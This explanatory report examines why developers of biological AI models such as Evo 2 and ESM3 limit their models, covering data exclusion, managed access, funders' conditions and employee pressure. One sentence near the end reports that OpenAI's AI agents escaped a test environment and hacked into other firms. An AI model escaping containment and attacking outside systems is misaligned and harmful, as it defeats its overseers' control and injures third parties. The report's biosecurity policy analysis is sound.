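# Why developers of biological AI models limit themselves, and whether the limits will last

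## Biological AI models, their developers and the limits they set themselves

A biological AI model is an artificial intelligence system trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, rather than on ordinary text. Biologists use these models to predict the shape of a protein, judge whether a mutation is likely to damage a gene, and design molecules that do not exist in nature. Other names for these models are biological design tools and AI-enabled biological tools. Universities, research institutes, drug companies and technology companies build them, and many publish the code, the data or the finished model for anyone to use. Some developers withhold part of this for biosecurity reasons, that is, to prevent deliberate or accidental harm from biological agents.

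Few laws require developers of biological AI models to restrict them. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, reviewed 18 laws, policies and guidance documents, 14 from the United States and four from the United Kingdom, and found none that creates an enforceable duty at the point where a model produces a protein design. Existing controls begin later, when somebody orders synthetic DNA or starts research on a listed pathogen. The paper came out of a hackathon, covers only protein engineering and had no independent legal check, so it is a rough guide to the law. But it does show why the restrictions discussed here are mostly self-imposed limits, meaning restrictions that a developer adopts for stated biosecurity reasons without being legally required to.

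### What the models do and why their outputs are dual use

A protein is a chain of amino acids, almost always drawn from the same twenty kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. ESM-2, a protein language model, was trained on millions of these strings to guess hidden letters from the rest. Training adjusted the model's parameters (also called weights) until they captured which combinations of amino acids tend to occur in working proteins. Researchers can use ESM-2 to score a mutation, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a narrower task. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counted 253 fine-tuned models, 58 of which started from ESM-2.

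Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, does something similar for genomes. It has 40 billion parameters and works on the four letters of DNA, predicting each letter from those before it. It can therefore write new DNA by continuing a sequence that a user supplies.

These abilities are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve beneficial or harmful ends. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies to bind haemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the influenza virus. The model could help to make a treatment, but because its underlying task is to make one protein bind tightly to another, a malicious user could also use it to make a viral surface protein bind more tightly to receptors on human cells. The paper makes a similar point about prediction. Models can increasingly predict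 which hosts a virus can infect and how mutations change that, which previously required animal experiments.

Genome models raise the same concern on a larger scale. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They then synthesised the designs, and the resulting viruses infected and killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. Bacteriophages do not infect people, but the worry is that a similar method might work for small viruses that do.

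Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished biological design tools from general-purpose language models, and later writers have largely kept the distinction. A language model such as GPT-4 can explain and troubleshoot, so its main danger is that it makes biological misuse easier for people without expertise. A biological design tool could help a capable user make a pathogen worse than any that exists. Sandbrink expected the two dangers to compound as developers connected the two kinds of system.

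*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) records no known case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause harm. It argues that research should cover every step from designing an agent to making and releasing it, because a design alone harms nobody. A developer that limits its model therefore accepts a disadvantage now to guard against a harm that, as of that paper, nobody had observed, which makes the restraint harder to explain and easier to abandon.

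### The kinds of limit, in the order of a model's life

The earliest way a developer can limit a model is through data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous material, such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans, out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of the protein model ESM3 excluded certain viral and other pathogen sequences. Epoch AI did not credit developers for removing data for reasons other than safety, such as duplication, low quality or copyright. Exclusion has a known weakness when the developer publishes the model's weights, because a user who has the missing data can fine-tune the model on it and recover the ability. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, adds that general-purpose AI agents may increasingly help users do this.

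Once the model is built, its developer can test it. Epoch AI distinguishes a risk-related evaluation, which tests whether the model can perform a dangerous task such as generating pathogenic sequences, from a risk assessment, which is a formal process of threat modelling or consultation with biosecurity experts before the decision to release. A statement in a paper that the benefits outweigh the risks counts as neither. Testing does not itself restrict anything, so it matters only to the extent that a bad result would change what the developer releases.

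Developers also decide how to release a model. Open weights let anyone download the parameters, run the model privately and modify it, and as Zakaria points out, nobody can recall the tool after that. A developer that withholds the weights can still change its mind. Some developers go further and keep the whole model in-house. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's survey of the field, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), reports that the companies Nabla and Isomorphic Labs give outsiders no access to their latest models. NTI considers this a drawback because outsiders cannot tell what the models can do. A company may also keep a model to itself simply because it is valuable, so a closed model is not necessarily limited in the sense that matters for biosecurity.

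Managed access falls between open release and secrecy. The developer lets approved users work with the model, usually through a hosted service. Users send requests and receive predictions or designs but never hold the weights, and the developer can check who is asking, keep records and block certain outputs. The term covers both tight and loose restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Google DeepMind restricts its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers. NTI counts ordinary commercial web services as managed access too, although they let people use the model's abilities fairly openly and withhold only the weights and data.

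The last kind of limit, a use-restriction licence, applies to a copy of the model the user already has. It forbids specified uses of the model or its outputs. The licence is a contract, so there is no technical barrier to those uses, and its effectiveness depends on whether the developer would discover a breach and what the developer would then do.

### How common the limits are

Epoch AI's database is the nearest thing to a census of biological AI models. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned it. The team searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and ChemRxiv, three large catalogues of scientific papers, for models released since September 2024, and collected roughly 34,000 candidate papers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and kept doubtful cases as well as clear ones. A second screening used the full texts. The team could not fetch the text of 643 papers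 automatically, so it downloaded 478 by hand and dropped the rest, which it would have had to buy individually. Another language model then extracted each AI model's size, training data, accessibility and safeguards.

The result was 1,196 models. Researchers individually reviewed the 72 they labelled "notable" because of a prominent developer, publication in a leading journal, more than 100 citations or widely used code. The other 1,124 entries were annotated by machine, but a person checked each one that had a recorded safeguard.

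Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard. The share would be lower without the database's frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of these, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all the other models. These percentages imply that about 38 models had a safeguard, of which about 21 were frontier language models. The other 17 or so were among the nearly 1,200 biological models or tools in the narrower sense.

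The two groups also relied on different methods. Nearly all the frontier language models with safeguards had filters on requests or answers during use, and 62% had restricted access. Of the 17 or so others, about eleven had safety techniques applied after the main training, about six had filtered training data, and one had output filters during use. This difference makes practical sense, because a company that runs its model as a service can inspect requests and answers, while a group that releases the weights has to add safeguards beforehand.

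Checks before release were as scarce as safeguards. About 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% had a reported risk-related evaluation. Frontier language models again made up most of both groups, leaving about a dozen other models with an assessment and about nine with an evaluation. Evo 2 is one of the few that had both.

Openness is normal. About 58% of the developers' entries came with the code needed to run the model, 46% with the training data, 28% with the training code and 23% with open weights, while 3.8% were available only through a programming interface. The entries without open weights cannot all be counted as cases of developers withholding them for safety, because Epoch AI's instructions were to leave the field blank if a paper did not mention weights, and many academics never get round to publishing theirs.

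Universities produced the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and then companies. The order changes among the notable models, where companies are far more prominent. Safeguards are also more common in that group, though the numbers are small. About 25 of the 72 notable models (35%) had one, and if the 72 include all the frontier language models, as seems likely, roughly four of the remaining fifty did. Villalobos and Atanasov reported the same tendency in an earlier Epoch AI dataset in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025). Fewer than 3% of its roughly 360 models had safeguards, but the most capable, such as ESM3 and the structure-prediction model AlphaFold 3, tended to have more. The two datasets select their models differently, so their similar totals are not evidence that the field hasn't changed.

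This division of labour matters to any explanation of restraint because investors and customers can put pressure on a company but have much less influence over a university group that publishes a model alongside a paper. Biological models are also fairly cheap to build. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs use about a hundredth of the computing power of those for frontier AI, and considers good data a tighter constraint than computing power. A limit adopted by one developer therefore does little to stop another from building a similar model without it.

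The database has several limitations. It records only what developers documented, so it misses any precaution that nobody wrote down. The manual check could remove safeguards that the software had reported by mistake, but could not find those it had missed. The published instructions for the software list four kinds of safeguard (data curation, evaluation, risk assessment and post-training techniques) but not licence clauses, which suggests that developers whose only limit is a licence may appear to have none. Epoch AI did not judge whether any safeguard works. It also has little information about models that biotechnology and drug companies build for their own use. It redacts the safeguard entries from the public version and shares them on request, so readers cannot easily check which models make up the 3.2%.

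### Whether the riskier models are the more restricted ones

Low overall figures are not necessarily alarming, because most biological models may pose little danger, and a field could reasonably leave those open while restricting the few dangerous ones. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools can be used to test whether this is happening. It was published in 2025 by RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank.

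Its researchers searched for tools in eight categories they had defined, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. Zakaria, of RAND Europe, gives the total as 1,131; *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that draws on the Index, gives 1,107. Both describe tools from 76 countries. The researchers narrowed these to 57 state-of-the-art tools and gave each a composite score that combined its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability.

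RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", the level of high concern. Several of those could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. It rated another 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 required no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and 82.5% of all 57 had at least one open component.

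The 61.5% has become the best-known number from the Index, but availability was part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red in the first place. The researchers avoided this problem when they compared capability alone with accessibility, and they found no correlation. If developers generally restricted tools in proportion to their danger, the more capable ones should have been harder to get. With only 57 tools, a weak relationship could have gone undetected, and Manlangit and colleagues observe that the Index does not name the tools, so outsiders cannot rescore them. Still, the finding counts against the comfortable reading of Epoch AI's figures, because there is no sign that the field as a whole matches its limits to the hazard, though individual developers may.

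### Safety frameworks, and their absence in biology

Frontier laboratories also differ from most biological developers in having published safety frameworks, which are company policies that set out in advance the safeguards required at named capability levels. *AI and Biological Risk Forecasting Key Capability Thresholds* summarises Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025. One threshold concerned a model that could help people with an undergraduate science background to make or obtain dangerous weapons, and a higher one concerned a model that could substantially help experts to develop new threats such as pandemic-capable agents. A model that reached the first threshold had to have the protections of AI Safety Level 3. The October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes these as stronger internal security against theft of the model and deployment restrictions aimed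 at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes OpenAI's safeguards for models of "High capability" in similar terms.

Comparable documents appear to be rare among developers of biological AI models. The evidence is indirect, because Epoch AI recorded practices model by model and did not ask whether developers had standing policies. But a developer that followed such a policy would normally have a risk assessment, and only about a dozen models outside the frontier group had one. Developers' small size may be part of the reason, since a university laboratory that releases one model with a paper has no compliance staff and perhaps no next release to plan for. Another reason, according to Zakaria, is that existing governance frameworks were developed around language models and rely on content filters and on training models to refuse harmful requests. These tools are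 poorly suited to software whose input and output are molecular structures.

The lack of a framework makes it easier for a developer to drop a limit when it becomes burdensome or when rivals do without it. If a company has published a threshold, outsiders can at least catch it ignoring or rewriting that threshold. A developer that decides release by release can exclude viral data from one model and include it in the next without breaking any promise, and outsiders may not notice the change.

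This record leaves open why some developers limit their models, when the law seldom requires it and nearly all of their peers report setting no limits, and whether those limits will last. Scientific norms, pressure from backers, expected regulation, fear of liability and commercial interest could each lead a developer to withhold weights or leave data out of a training set, so the act alone does not reveal the motive. Whether the limits last depends partly on that motive. A developer that closed its model to please an investor has reason to reopen it when the investor loses interest, whereas one that acted out of conviction may keep it closed for longer, at least while it can afford to.

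## Scientific norms and reputation as reasons for restraint

Some scientists may limit their biological AI models because they believe it would be wrong to hand out a tool for designing pathogens, or because they expect colleagues to think less of them if they did. Concern for reputation may be less durable than conviction because it restrains scientists only when others can see what they do.

Scientific norms and reputation are the most persuasive explanation where commercial and legal explanations are weakest. Arc Institute is a non-profit that gave its Evo model away, and no law required it to leave anything out of the training data. Its researchers still removed the genomes of hazardous viruses.

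### How a small field can discipline its members

Few groups have the computing power and expertise to train a leading biological model, and their members review each other's papers, compete for the same grants and often write papers together. A researcher who dismisses a safety concern may later need something from the person who raised it, so criticism carries some weight even when no rule backs it.

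With Evo, for example, the critics and the developers were partly the same people, which made the criticism hard for the developers to ignore. After Evo's release, Bloomfield and colleagues published an article in *Science* about the risks of such models, *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance* (2024). Three of its ten authors, Madelena Ng, Ashley Lewis and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, had carried out the ethics and safety investigation for Evo. Ng and Hernandez-Boussard then did the same for Evo 2, with Steven Dillmann and Jaspreet Pannu, another of the article's authors.

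Scientists may also fear that a single incident would discredit them all. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 report mainly about frontier laboratories, that one "screw-up" would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine. He was speaking about AI in biology generally, so his remark is evidence that the fear exists but not that it has changed any developer's decision.

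Fear of shared disgrace also gives each group little reason to hold back unless colleagues reward care or punish carelessness. A group that holds back ends up with a weaker model but gets only a small share of the benefit, because the whole field shares the public's trust. For the same reason, a careless group keeps what it gains while the damage is spread over everyone else.

Formal peer review is one way to do that, but it comes late. Arc Institute released Evo 2's weights, code and data with a preprint in February 2025, and Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reported on the version in *Nature* about a year later. The journal's reviewers could ask for more tests, but they could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Colleagues consulted beforehand have a much better chance of changing what is released.

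Biologists have restrained themselves before. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines for its grantees the following year. The episode shows that scientists can hold back before anyone has been harmed. But because a funder took over enforcement within about two years, it is weak evidence of how long restraint lasts on norms alone.

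### What Arc Institute left out of Evo and Evo 2

In *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, Nguyen, Poli and colleagues described training the first Evo on about 300 billion letters of DNA from bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms similar to bacteria), and the viruses and plasmids found in them. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, "for safety considerations".

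They did this in stages, which took more work than a token gesture would have needed. They kept a type of virus only if the source database linked it to a bacterial or archaeal host at least twice. They then removed 19 named families, including those of the coronaviruses, influenza viruses and poxviruses, along with 12 orders, which are broader groupings. Finally, they dropped viruses whose classification was too vague to judge.

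The exclusion barely limited the first Evo, however, because the model covered bacteria and archaea, and viruses of animals and plants fell outside its subject anyway. Evo 2 is a better test of the developers' conviction because they added the genomes of humans, plants and other eukaryotes and presented the model as covering all domains of life. The viruses that infect those organisms would have been a natural addition, but the team left them out again.

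In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explained that they did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease. They cited the experts who had written about Evo's risks and said they had worked with them on the exclusion and on safety tests. They also cited the voluntary commitments that protein designers drew up in 2024.

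The tests checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of eukaryotic viruses, its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses, and deliberate attempts to elicit such proteins produced effectively random sequences. The order of events helps to separate the motives. The *Science* article cannot explain the exclusion, which came before it, although people concerned about safety were already on the team. The more extensive testing came after the article, and outside criticism probably did influence it.

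Arc Institute released everything else: the parameters of the versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, the code for training and running them, the full training dataset and a web tool for generating sequences. Brixi and colleagues acknowledged that further training on a specific task might get round the exclusion, and advised caution. They accepted that risk so that other researchers could examine and build on the model.

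### What EvolutionaryScale left out of ESM3

EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein language models, filtered the data for the open version of ESM3 to remove sequences that resembled potentially concerning viral proteins. It also removed the open model's ability to follow prompts related to viruses and toxins. It did not filter the larger, 98-billion-parameter model, which Brixi and colleagues list as closed.

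The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US government's AI Safety Institute, describes how the developers tested the filter. They compared how well two versions of ESM3, one trained without the concerning sequences and one trained with them, predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins. They checked the predictions against laboratory measurements that other researchers had collected to evaluate protein models in general. The filtered version did worse on viral proteins, but its performance on other proteins did not suffer unduly. The Center praised the method because it turned a performance benchmark that developers already knew into a safety test.

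The company filtered only the open model, which suggests that it was concerned about who could use a model capable of modelling dangerous viruses and did not consider it wrong to build one. That is a coherent safety position, but it is weaker evidence of scientific conviction than Arc Institute's choice, because a company has ordinary business reasons to keep its best model closed. Those reasons don't explain why it filtered the open version, but it may have done so with its customers and investors in mind.

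The two cases are also not fully independent. Patrick Hsu, a senior author of both Evo papers, declared in the Evo 2 paper that he is a board observer at EvolutionaryScale. This is consistent with a small field in which practices spread through personal ties. The best-known examples of data exclusion may therefore reflect the views of one circle of people more than a norm that many groups reached separately.

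### Openness as a competing norm

Scientists also have a strong norm of sharing their methods and results so that others can check and reuse them. Nguyen and colleagues said they released Evo openly to promote transparency and begin a dialogue with other scientists. Yet in a supplement on ethics they also called for agreed guardrails against harmful use, such as access controls and usage audits, both of which are nearly impossible to apply to an openly released model.

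Data exclusion eases this conflict, which may explain why these two developers chose it for their open models. A developer can publish its code, weights and remaining data and still say it withheld the most dangerous part. Managed access is harder because someone has to decide which researchers may use the model. The norms may therefore influence which kind of limit a developer adopts as much as whether it adopts one.

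Other researchers doubt that restrictions are justified at all. *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, published in 2026 by Rosetta Commons, a collaboration of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, summarises their case. Turning a digital design into a working pathogen remains difficult, and there is little good data connecting a pathogen's genetic sequence to traits such as how easily it spreads. Biological AI models can also help develop antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. Poorly designed safeguards would do the most harm to researchers in under-resourced places, who rely on open software to study disease.

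Those who favour restriction reply that access can be tiered so that only vetted researchers use the most sensitive data and models. The Johns Hopkins Center takes this approach but applies it narrowly. It argues that many biological models need no safety measures and that evaluators should begin with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, such as designing virus variants that evade immunity.

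Most of this disagreement is about facts, namely whether a particular model would help somebody start a pandemic and by how much. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks giving such help is acceptable. Relman said that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. Experiments can't easily settle the matter. As Steph Guerra of RAND pointed out in the same report, nobody can run a study in which someone builds a bioweapon.

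Scientists don't agree on when releasing a biological model counts as misconduct, which weakens norms as an explanation for restraint. They can punish a colleague for fabricating data because they agree on what fabrication is. But a developer who releases everything can sincerely claim to be following scientific norms, and so can one who withholds the weights.

### Whether reputation works when nobody can trace the harm

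Reputation deters people best when others can connect a harm to whoever contributed to it. With biological models this would often be impossible. After an attack, investigators might recover the agent's genetic sequence, but that would not normally show which software produced it. The attacker could have combined several tools, or fine-tuned a downloaded model on a private computer. The developer of an open model could then deny any involvement, and might not know whether the model had been used.

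If a developer runs a hosted service instead of publishing its model's weights, its records could help investigators establish its part in a harm. Fear of blame after an incident may therefore weigh more heavily on developers who control access than on those who publish their weights, whereas a safety norm should do the opposite. Well-known developers also have a reason for care that obscure ones lack, because the public might blame the most famous model whether or not anyone had used it.

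Reputation can also restrain developers earlier, at release, when colleagues judge them by their visible precautions. Openness helps to enforce safety at this stage because outsiders can check a developer's claims. Anyone with the expertise can examine Evo 2's training data, which Arc Institute published, but outsiders must largely take a company's word about a closed model. The Johns Hopkins Center urged the government to develop tools for detecting sensitive data in a model's training set, partly so that others could verify developers' claims to have excluded such data.

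Developers seem to expect credit for their precautions. NVIDIA, the chip maker that co-developed Evo 2, lists the exclusion of eukaryotic viruses under "Safety" in a table of the model's key features. But the audience does not always look closely. Arc Institute said in its public announcement of Evo 2, *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), that the scientists had excluded "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms". The paper describes excluding only viruses. Evo 2 reused all of the first Evo's training data, which included *Staphylococcus aureus* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, two bacteria that commonly infect people.

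Press coverage did not always correct this kind of overstatement. Marrogi and McCarty's article *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, published on the day of the launch, warned that bad actors could misuse an open model and said the exclusion would make this harder. It also said that researchers could fine-tune Evo 2 for free, but did not mention the developers' warning that further training might defeat the exclusion. If developers get much the same credit for weak precautions as for strong ones, reputation encourages them to announce precautions but gives them less reason to make them effective.

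### Leading groups and the long tail

Any norm of restraint seems to be limited to a few leading groups. Epoch AI's figures imply that, excluding frontier language models, only about 8% of notable models had a documented safeguard, compared with just over 1% of less prominent ones. The 8% represents only about four models, but the gap is consistent with more visible groups taking more care.

Concern for reputation explains the gap fairly well. Arc Institute had biosecurity researchers on its team, expected to release a successor, and knew that experts would read its papers closely. Many smaller developers lack these incentives. They may also judge, often correctly, that their models are harmless, in which case the lack of a safeguard is not evidence about their values.

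A norm among leading groups does not bind everyone who can use their work. Rosetta Commons notes that researchers have already restored a model's hidden abilities by fine-tuning it on public data. If even one group does this and publishes the result, the original exclusion loses much of its value.

Leading groups can still influence other developers through what they publish. A laboratory that builds on Evo 2 or reuses its training data inherits the exclusion whether or not it agrees with it, and many will have no reason to add the missing viruses. Researchers who study viruses, often to develop vaccines and treatments, are the most likely to add them, and they can justify doing so by the same scientific norms.

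## Pressure from investors, pharmaceutical partners and employees

Investors, pharmaceutical partners and employees have more power over a developer than fellow scientists, who can criticise a release but seldom stop it. The developer may need the money or labour of these groups to build the model. In principle, investors, partners or employees could each demand a limit and punish the developer for dropping it. But they would have to want the limit and know enough about the model to notice if it was missing.

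There is little public evidence that investors, pharmaceutical partners and employees press developers of biological AI models to limit themselves. Charitable funders have put biosecurity conditions for AI models in writing. There are reasonable arguments for investors and drug companies to do the same, but hardly any documented cases. The employees who have spoken out most visibly work for companies that build general-purpose AI.

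### Investors

A venture capital firm buys part of a young company and hopes to sell its share for much more a few years later, when the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger one buys it. A scandal before then could sharply reduce the share's value. Before investing, the firm examines the company's finances, legal position and technology (due diligence), and it can refuse to invest if it finds problems. Afterwards it often has a seat on the board, and the company will probably need more money within a year or two.

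Aparupa Sengupta and Helia Samani of NTI argue for using this power in a guest opinion piece for ImpactAlpha, *With oversight lagging, biotech VCs must lead on safety*. They say that one biosafety incident can bring investigations, lawsuits and lasting damage to a start-up's reputation, and that a biotechnology company's valuation depends partly on its credibility. One of their examples is EcoHealth Alliance, an American research non-profit that faced several investigations and a suspension of its funding, although nobody had conclusively linked its projects to the origin of COVID-19.

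The example applies less well to AI, because EcoHealth's critics could point to particular grants and laboratories, but investigators could seldom trace an attack to a model. An investor in a model developer therefore has less reason to fear being caught up in a scandal. Sengupta and Samani also report that some investors have begun to ask about containment protocols, incident response and internal oversight before they fund a company. They name none of these investors, and containment is mainly a concern for laboratories. A company that only writes software could answer a question about containment well even if nobody had checked what its model could design.

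NTI has been trying to interest investors in biosecurity since at least 2019. In a fact sheet on its plans for that year, it wrote that biosecurity was "not typically top of mind for investors" and proposed making it a condition of funding. NTI estimated that a company would spend $2,500 to $25,000 on biosecurity at an early stage and more than $500,000 while growing. It calculated that one per cent of the roughly $480 million invested in 38 early-stage synthetic biology deals in 2017 would have been almost $5 million. That is about $126,000 per deal, five times the top of NTI's early-stage range, so a much smaller percentage would have covered early-stage spending.

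Investors' lack of interest therefore probably has more to do with growth than with cost. Investors want a start-up to win customers quickly, but vetting users slows sales, and leaving viral data out of a model may put off vaccine makers. Investors would also bear only a tiny part of the damage from a pandemic, while any revenue lost to caution would directly reduce their returns.

No public investment agreement appears to require a limit on a biological AI model. Investors rarely publish their terms, so some private agreements may require one. But an unpublished condition can't influence other developers, and the investor can drop it without outsiders noticing.

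### Charitable funders

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, sets the clearest written conditions. Its form for applicants who want to build AI tools, *AI tool risk identification* (2026), covers biological AI models as well as language models and agents. Applicants score how much more easily an expert could cause harm with the tool than with existing methods, and how much the tool would lower the barrier for non-experts. They also rate its autonomy and weigh its benefits against its risks. They describe who will have access, whether they have filtered the training data, and who has tested the model for safety. Anyone who plans a fully open release has to justify it.

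CEPI's staff can accept the proposal, ask for more information, refer it for further review, require extra oversight before CEPI pays any money, or reject it. CEPI can also insist on an evaluation by outside experts or on managed access, and it may pay for work to reduce the risk, which matters because a small university group might otherwise have no budget for safeguards. In a checklist for organisations that already hold awards, CEPI (2026) requires the form from anyone who uses or develops AI tools to predict or modify viral sequences.

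CEPI can therefore see more than most investors and has a credible threat. Its main weakness is that applicants, who want the grant, score themselves. The form dates only from February 2026, and there appears to be no public example of a developer restricting a model because CEPI demanded it. The form may still have some effect by prompting applicants to consider the risks. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 experts for *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* and reported that many developers and users were unaware of the potential biosecurity risks.

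Funders also want their money to benefit as many people as possible, which can lead them to favour openness. CEPI gave $1.1 million to Apriori Bio, a company whose AI platform studies how viruses might mutate, for work on H3N2 influenza. According to BioPharma Boardroom's *Apriori Bio Secures $1.1 Million from CEPI to Enhance AI-Driven Vaccine Platform*, CEPI's biosecurity department supports the project, and the partners will publish the results and related data openly. That promise need not include the model itself. CEPI still has to decide how much of the work it can safely share, because forecasting viral mutations is close to the ability for which the Global Risk Index rated several tools "Red".

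NTI and CEPI have tried to make such conditions normal through a pledge launched in June 2024. Signatories promise to review the biosecurity of proposals before funding them and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. The text, NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), mentions research done entirely on computers whose results could be harmful once turned into physical material. It gives examples of contract clauses that would let a funder suspend or end a grant after a major violation, but each signatory decides how to carry out the pledge.

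NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, a web page that includes news from 2026, lists only three signatories: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* (2025) names the same three as the inaugural signatories. Larger organisations, including Open Philanthropy and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, have attended the related meetings, as NTI reported after the first one, but neither of those two is on the list, and nor is any venture capital firm.

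Sentinel Bio's influence comes mostly from paying for other people's biosecurity work. Its collaboration with CEPI supports safeguards for CEPI's AI platform for vaccine design, and it helped fund the report by Carter and colleagues and Epoch AI's database. It also joined CEPI in backing the protein designers' voluntary commitments at a Washington event described in Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025). Much of the effort to restrain developers, and much of the evidence about how little they are restrained, therefore depends on the same few funders. Developers can ignore these funders' conditions if they don't need the money, and may stop complying when a grant ends.

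### Drug companies and distributors

Pharmaceutical partners can have as much leverage as investors, especially over a start-up with only a few customers. They can test a model on their own problems before paying for it, and can refuse to renew a contract. They mainly want designs that work, and they want to keep their unpublished targets and molecules secret. Alacrita, a consultancy that does due diligence in the life sciences, considers intellectual property the most important issue when a partner examines how a biotechnology company uses AI. It says that licensing talks can stall if confidential material has leaked through an uncontrolled tool, and that a founder who can't say where the company's data goes may get a worse price. Alacrita is only one firm and sells advice on these matters, but its account fits the partners' interests.

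Commercial pressure can lead a developer to close a model without checking it for misuse. A developer might keep its weights private and serve only a few drug companies because they pay for an advantage over their rivals. Chai-2, an antibody-design model, is available only to partners. This arrangement keeps the model from most potential attackers, but the developer may never have tested whether the model can design something dangerous. If the developer later finds that it can earn more by selling access widely, it may have no other safeguard in place.

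Confidentiality could make misuse harder to detect. Carter and colleagues discuss screening users' requests and the model's outputs, and attaching signed records of the design process so that DNA synthesis companies can better judge a customer's intentions. A drug company with an unpublished target has good reason to object if a developer keeps or shares such records. It may prefer to run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. Automatic screening that stores no data would ease the conflict but leave less evidence for an investigator. Partners may also resist data exclusion because it could make models perform worse, as some of the experts interviewed by Carter and colleagues feared.

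Drug companies could require misuse checks in their contracts, or in the codes of conduct that many of them issue to suppliers. Partnership contracts are mostly confidential, so it is unclear whether any company has done this for biological AI models.

Distributors have a different kind of leverage. Arc Institute trained Evo 2 for several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA processors, worked with NVIDIA's engineers and released the model partly through NVIDIA's BioNeMo software. NVIDIA was therefore well placed to insist on safeguards, but there is no public sign that it did. The first Evo had already left out the same viruses as Evo 2, and Carter and colleagues say that Arc Institute, Stanford University and the company TogetherAI developed it. If they are right, the exclusion can't have originated with NVIDIA. In the Evo 2 announcement, NVIDIA's director of digital biology praised Arc Institute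 for releasing the model's capabilities broadly. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to favour wide release, because it sells processors and benefits when more people run models.

### Employees and advisers

Employees usually know the most about a model before its release. They can see which data went into it and how it performed in safety tests, and they may notice if managers ignore a bad result. They can object internally, refuse to do the work, resign or warn the public. This pressure is most effective when the employees are hard to replace, as people who can train large models often are.

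The largest recent example of staff speaking out is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta employed 1,116 of the signatories, or 98%. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

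The letter shows that many skilled employees will sign a statement of concern about safety alongside staff of rival companies. It is much weaker evidence that employees can force a company to hold back. The signatories addressed the government, and Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. They also faced little opposition from their employers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive signed it.

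OpenAI did pause some training that month, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other firms.

In an earlier letter, employees came closer to defending a specific limit. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff of the two companies urged limits on military uses of AI and accused US officials of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. The signatories wanted to show that employees at both companies were united. Similar joint pressure could help a biosecurity limit survive competition, because a company has less to fear from a rival whose staff insist on the same restriction.

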